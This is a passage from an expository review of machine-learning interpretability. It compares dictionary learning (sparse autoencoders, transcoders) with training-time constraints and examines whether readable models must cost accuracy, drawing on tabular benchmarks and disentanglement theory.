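To avoid choosing winners after the fact, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding dictionary probes to the options slightly lowered average performance on new examples, though the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding them also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. Compared directly with ordinary logistic regression, dictionary probes did worse when some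 labels were wrong, and often when the test text differed from the training text.

The readable descriptions helped in one respect. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a language model ranked eight dictionary units by how relevant their descriptions were, from "mentions of living rooms" first to "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last. Using only the top-ranked unit raised the AUC on altered text by 0.024.

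Defenders of dictionary learning can reply that it can reveal concepts nobody thought of, while a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept. Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods for specific concepts and sparse autoencoders for exploration. But Kantamneni and colleagues also used dictionary units to look for mislabelled data and misleading patterns in datasets, and simpler methods found the same problems. The case for using dictionaries for discovery is reasonable, but it needs more examples in which simpler methods fail.

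### A test against known units

Most of these disputes persist because nobody knows a language model's true features. In October 2026, *Sparse Transformer* partly avoided this problem by using its small story-writing model, whose layers each have 8,192 mostly readable units and keep only 8 active. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving both the correct number of units and of active units. For each of the layer's own units, they then found the dictionary direction most similar to that unit's output direction.

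The table gives the average cosine similarity, where 1 would be perfect recovery. A dictionary of random directions would score roughly 0.24.

| Sparsity rule in the dictionary | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 8 active units per token | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| 4 active units per token | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| 8 active units on average | 0.411 | 0.701 |

The autoencoder's result is poor given how well the test suited it. The layer's output was a sum of eight directions from a fixed list, as the method assumes, and the true list would have given a perfect reconstruction. Training found a different list that left an error of only 3.8%. The transcoder's error was 1.0%. The researchers suggest that having to reproduce the layer's response to every input rules out many convenient but wrong solutions.

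The transcoder may have had an advantage because it has the same form as the layer it was copying. It kept its lead when the researchers changed the sparsity rule, which made the match less exact, but every version still shared the layer's basic design. The test also covers only one layer of a small model, and in a conventional network nobody could set the dictionary's size correctly in advance. The result is still good evidence for preferring transcoders on feed-forward layers, although an average similarity of 0.709 leaves considerable room for improvement.

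### Comparison with constraints during training

In a network trained with a top-K layer, a person reads the same units the network computes with, and the contributions of the few active units add up exactly to the layer's output. In a weight-sparse model, a person follows the connections the network itself uses. Neither constraint guarantees readable units. A sparse autoencoder leaves the original network's performance unchanged, and the number of active dictionary units can be fixed, but those units may not match anything the network computes. The reconstruction also leaves out part of the activations, and the missing part could contain the feature someone is looking for.

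Only the developer can impose a constraint on a model's training run, and the developer must supply any extra compute it needs before the model is released. The extra compute that OpenAI's weight-sparse models needed is not directly comparable with the figure of 10% of GPT-4's compute, which concerns one layer and applies only when the model runs on the reconstruction.

Anyone with access to a model's weights can train a dictionary after the model is trained, for whichever layers matter. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 units for Gemma-2-2B, and each took about 12 hours on one A100 chip. At that rate, one dictionary for each of the model's 26 layers would take 13 days. But analysts have to train new dictionaries for every new model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

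Tracing circuits adds to the analyst's work. Two layers with 16,000 dictionary units each have 256 million possible connections between them, far too many to test by changing one unit at a time. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate the connections from recorded activations, using a regression that favours few nonzero links. On a benchmark of ordinary network components, this method was about as accurate as methods that intervene on the network, and much faster. However, the regression finds statistical dependence between units, and Yin and colleagues do not treat its links as exact causal effects. In a weight-sparse model, by contrast, the only possible connections are the few nonzero weights.

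Some researchers combine dictionary learning with training constraints. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model around a fixed sparse autoencoder, so that the model's activations become sparse combinations of the dictionary's directions while the model keeps most of its performance. A 2026 version trains the model and the dictionary together and keeps the directions nearly perpendicular to each other, so that each activation vector has only one possible description. This removes much of the doubt about whether the dictionary fits the network, but it gives up the main advantage of dictionary learning, which is that the network doesn't have to change.

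## Whether readable features must cost accuracy

Constraints during training can reduce a network's accuracy, unlike dictionary learning. Reported losses so far range from none on knee X-rays to more than ten percentage points on some bird and scene datasets. Some researchers think these losses are usually avoidable, because many models fit the same data about equally well and a readable one is often among them. Others reply that any restriction rules out some models, possibly including the best. Both claims can be true, and which matters more depends largely on the amount of data and the size of the network.

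### Many models that fit about equally well

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. The argument depends on the Rashomon set, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines as all the models whose training loss is below a chosen threshold. Rudin reasons that if this set is large and varied, simpler functions can probably approximate some of its members closely enough to also belong to the set.

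Suppose the most accurate model is 2*x* + 0.01*x*³, for *x* between −1 and 1. The straight line 2*x* never differs from it by more than 0.01, so anyone who can tolerate that difference can use the line instead. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves, under certain assumptions, that a Rashomon set, the set of models about as accurate as the best one, contains simpler models of this kind. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise enlarges the set. When outcomes are partly random, no model can predict them well, and more models are about equally good.

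Rudin gives several examples. COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 factors. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes were equally accurate. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved performance significantly.

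These examples all have inputs that people already understand, and Rudin makes the claim mainly for such data. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a photograph with typical parts from the training images, and reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. By this argument, a readable model likely exists, but Rudin accepts that finding one may be difficult.

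### What a restriction removes

The opposing argument needs no definition of readability. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, call the full set of models *H* and the interpretable ones *H*ᵢ. Every model in *H*ᵢ is also in *H*, so

lowest error in *H* ≤ lowest error in *H*ᵢ.

Forbidding superposition in a layer of fixed width is a restriction of this kind. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, with each feature present 1% of the time, sharing the dimensions gave an error of about 0.00015 and dropping a feature gave 0.01. More data cannot close this gap, because without superposition the layer has no room for the third feature.

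The loss of accuracy could be large in a language model even if each missing feature is rare. Suppose a million features would be useful, each on one token in a million. A layer with 10,000 units and one feature per unit has to leave out 990,000 of them, so on average it lacks about one useful feature per token.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that the two arguments conflict, creating a trade-off, only if none of the accurate models is interpretable. In the three-feature example, the readable network counts as accurate only if the permitted increase in error is at least 0.00985. The argument from superposition also depends on keeping the layer's width fixed, since a wider layer has room for the missing features.

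### Approximation error and estimation error

So far, the comparison has been between the best models available. Training has only a limited sample of data and may choose a worse one. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore divide a trained model's error on new examples into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error.

The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the permitted set could achieve. The estimation error is how much worse the trained model is than that. A restriction can raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged. It often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit chance patterns in the training data. The restricted model is more accurate if the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises.

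A standard bound on the estimation error is roughly proportional to √(*k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *k* is the capacity of the set of models. A common measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way. Suppose the estimation error equals √(*k*/*n*), and the capacity is 100 for the full set of models and 10 for the readable set.

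| Training examples | Estimation error, *k* = 100 | Estimation error, *k* = 10 | Readable model wins if it adds less approximation error than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.216 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0032 | 0.0068 |

If a readability constraint adds 0.02 to the approximation error, the readable model is more accurate up to about 117,000 examples and less accurate beyond that. The same constraint can therefore improve accuracy in a small medical study but reduce it in a large one.

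The advantage can disappear even with little data. Dziugaite and colleagues note that when a set contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to *k*/*n* instead of √(*k*/*n*). With 10,000 examples, the full set's estimation error would then be 0.01. If the readable set contains no such model and its estimation error shrinks at the slower rate, that error is 0.032, so the restriction increases both parts of the error.

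A restriction can also make training harder without ruling out any accurate predictions. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". No efficient algorithm can learn such rules in general and return them in this form, unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same. But the rule can be rewritten as a longer list of conditions that must all hold, beginning "(A or C or E) and (A or C or F)", which makes identical predictions. Algorithms can learn this second form efficiently by treating every possible three-way "or" as a new input. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 64,000 of these combinations.

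### How far the bounds apply to deep networks

For deep networks, these bounds are usually too loose to predict anything. The image classifier ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images. If the capacity is roughly the number of weights, √(*k*/*n*) is about 4.4. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound allows any result. Yet the network classifies about three quarters of new images correctly.

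Dziugaite and colleagues note that the effective capacity of a set of models on the actual data can be much smaller than its VC dimension. Their analysis also assumes two classes, training that finds the model with the lowest training error, and a definition of "interpretable" that does not depend on the training sample. Deep learning often violates at least the second assumption.

Any network's error can still be divided into these two kinds, which suggests where constraints should reduce accuracy most. A language model trained on a vast amount of text should have a relatively small estimation error, so restricting it at a fixed size can improve accuracy only a little and may reduce it a lot. OpenAI's sparse models are consistent with this, since they became less capable when more weights were set to zero at a fixed size. Steerling's scaling runs were too limited to show how the loss changes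 with much more data and compute.

### Readable models on tabular benchmarks

Tables of data with named columns are the best test of Rudin's claim, because researchers have compared readable and unreadable models on the same datasets with similar tuning. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes early work by Hand, who found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

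Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets by hand from 1,053. They tried a default setting and 200 random settings of each tunable model, and averaged the predictions of good settings. The most accurate readable model was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which predicts with a sum of curves:

*f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + terms for some pairs of columns.

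A reader can plot each term to see its effect. The main competitors were LightGBM and CatBoost, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, and RealMLP, a neural network.

Elo ratings summarise how often one model beats another, and a 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss. "Improvability" is the percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to match the best model's, averaged over datasets.

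| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and averaged | Improvability, tuned and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1489 | 7.6% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

With default settings, EBM and LightGBM performed almost equally well. After equal tuning, LightGBM's rating implies that it would beat EBM about 80% of the time. This larger advantage doesn't fit Rudin's suspicion that researchers exaggerate the advantage of complex models by tuning the simple ones poorly.

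The difference may still be small in absolute terms. For yes-or-no tasks, the benchmark defines error as 1 minus the AUC. If the best model had an AUC of 0.950, an improvability of 14.4% would mean that EBM had an AUC of about 0.942. Whether a difference of 0.008 matters depends on the decision the model is used for.

The best models have since improved considerably. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the benchmark's results as of October 2026, when tabular foundation models led the ranking. These networks have already trained on many tables, mostly artificial ones, and predict the answers for a new table from its labelled rows without further training. The table gives the improvability of the two leading models and the older ones.

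| Model | All 51 datasets | 13 regression datasets | 38 classification datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 4.4% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| LightGBM | 17.1% | 10.6% | 19.3% |
| EBM | 20.6% | 16.4% | 22.1% |

An improvability of 20.6% means an error about 26% above the best, compared with about 21% above the best for LightGBM. Using EBM instead of boosted trees therefore loses relatively little accuracy, but using it instead of a leading foundation model loses much more. Rudin suggested defining the Rashomon set relative to the accuracy of boosted trees. If the set is instead defined relative to the leading foundation models, a model can drop out of it without becoming less accurate.

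This comparison does not isolate the effect of readability, because the foundation models were also trained extensively on other tables. Readable models might benefit from such training too. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that estimates the curves of an additive model in a single pass. The benchmark also keeps each dataset fixed, so it cannot test whether reading a model helps people improve the data, as happened in New York. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that constructing better input columns could change the ranking.

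EBM's disadvantage relative to LightGBM is larger in regression, where the model predicts a number, than in classification. By their Elo ratings, LightGBM would win about 89% of regression comparisons and 66% of classification ones, though the regression figure is based on only 13 datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, led in regression, but no method led consistently in classification. According to a rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, similar results from very different algorithms indicate a large Rashomon set. By that rule, classification may offer more room for readable models, but Billa and colleagues included no unreadable models to test this. In their study, methods designed to produce sparse models also took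 significantly longer to train.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) observes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on interactions among many inputs. For example, an explainable boosting machine that combines at most two inputs at a time cannot represent an effect that appears only when three are combined, however much data it is trained on.

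*XNNTab* (2025) tests a readable neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder. On seven datasets, its scores were within 0.01 of an ordinary neural network's, on a scale from 0 to 1. But XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, was the better choice for accuracy on six of the seven, scoring up to 0.064 higher.

### Why accuracy cannot identify the right features

Even if a readable model loses no accuracy, training may produce an equally accurate one with mixed features. Locatello and colleagues proved a general result like this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). It concerns data generated from two or more independent factors, such as the size and brightness of a shape in a picture. An unsupervised method, which is given only the pictures, cannot reliably recover the factors without further assumptions about the method and the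 data. Even infinite data would not help, according to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

To see why, suppose size *s* and brightness *t* are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two mixtures:

*a* = (*s* + *t*)/√2 and *b* = (*s* − *t*)/√2.

These are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A program could draw every picture from *a* and *b* by first converting them back to *s* and *t*. It would produce the same pictures equally often, so nobody can tell from any collection of pictures which pair is the original. But if size increases from 0 to 1 while brightness stays at 0, both *a* and *b* increase to 0.71. A unit that tracks *a* therefore responds to a mixture of size and brightness.

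The same method works for independent factors with other continuous distributions, because one can stretch each factor into a bell curve, mix the results and reverse the stretching. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that in the general proof, a change in any one true factor changes all the learned ones.

Constraints on shape cannot rule out these mixtures. Since *a* has the same distribution as size, fuzzy sets for "low", "medium" and "high" would have the same overlap and coverage for both. Fixing the number of units does not help, because both descriptions use two units. Neuro-fuzzy networks mostly avoid the problem because their inputs already have names.

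A limit on the number of active units is different because it adds an assumption about the data. The theorem applies to factors with a continuous distribution, not to features that are exactly zero on most inputs. If one feature is present and the other absent, their values are (1, 0), but mixtures of the two have values (0.71, 0.71). A limit of one active unit therefore favours the unmixed description. This works only if the true features are also the sparsest description, which they are not in feature absorption.

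The *Commentary* names explicit supervision, implicit supervision and built-in assumptions as ways around the theorem. Concept labels are explicit supervision, since they specify which unit should track size. Pairs of pictures can provide implicit supervision. If two pictures differ only in size, both *a* and *b* change, so a method that requires just one factor to change can reject the mixture. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, knowing how many factors differ within each pair is enough to separate them, even without knowing which ones differ. In the same year, Khemakhem and colleagues proved that a model can recover the factors, apart from their order and scale, if it is also given a variable that changes their distributions in enough different ways, such as a class label or the time of each observation.

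Despite the theorem, training may still find the separate factors in practice, because real data may have structure that leads it towards them. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also notes that the proof covers only independent factors, though its authors expect a similar result for dependent ones. The theorem doesn't directly cover networks trained on labelled tasks, but the rotated French-and-code layer has the same ambiguity.
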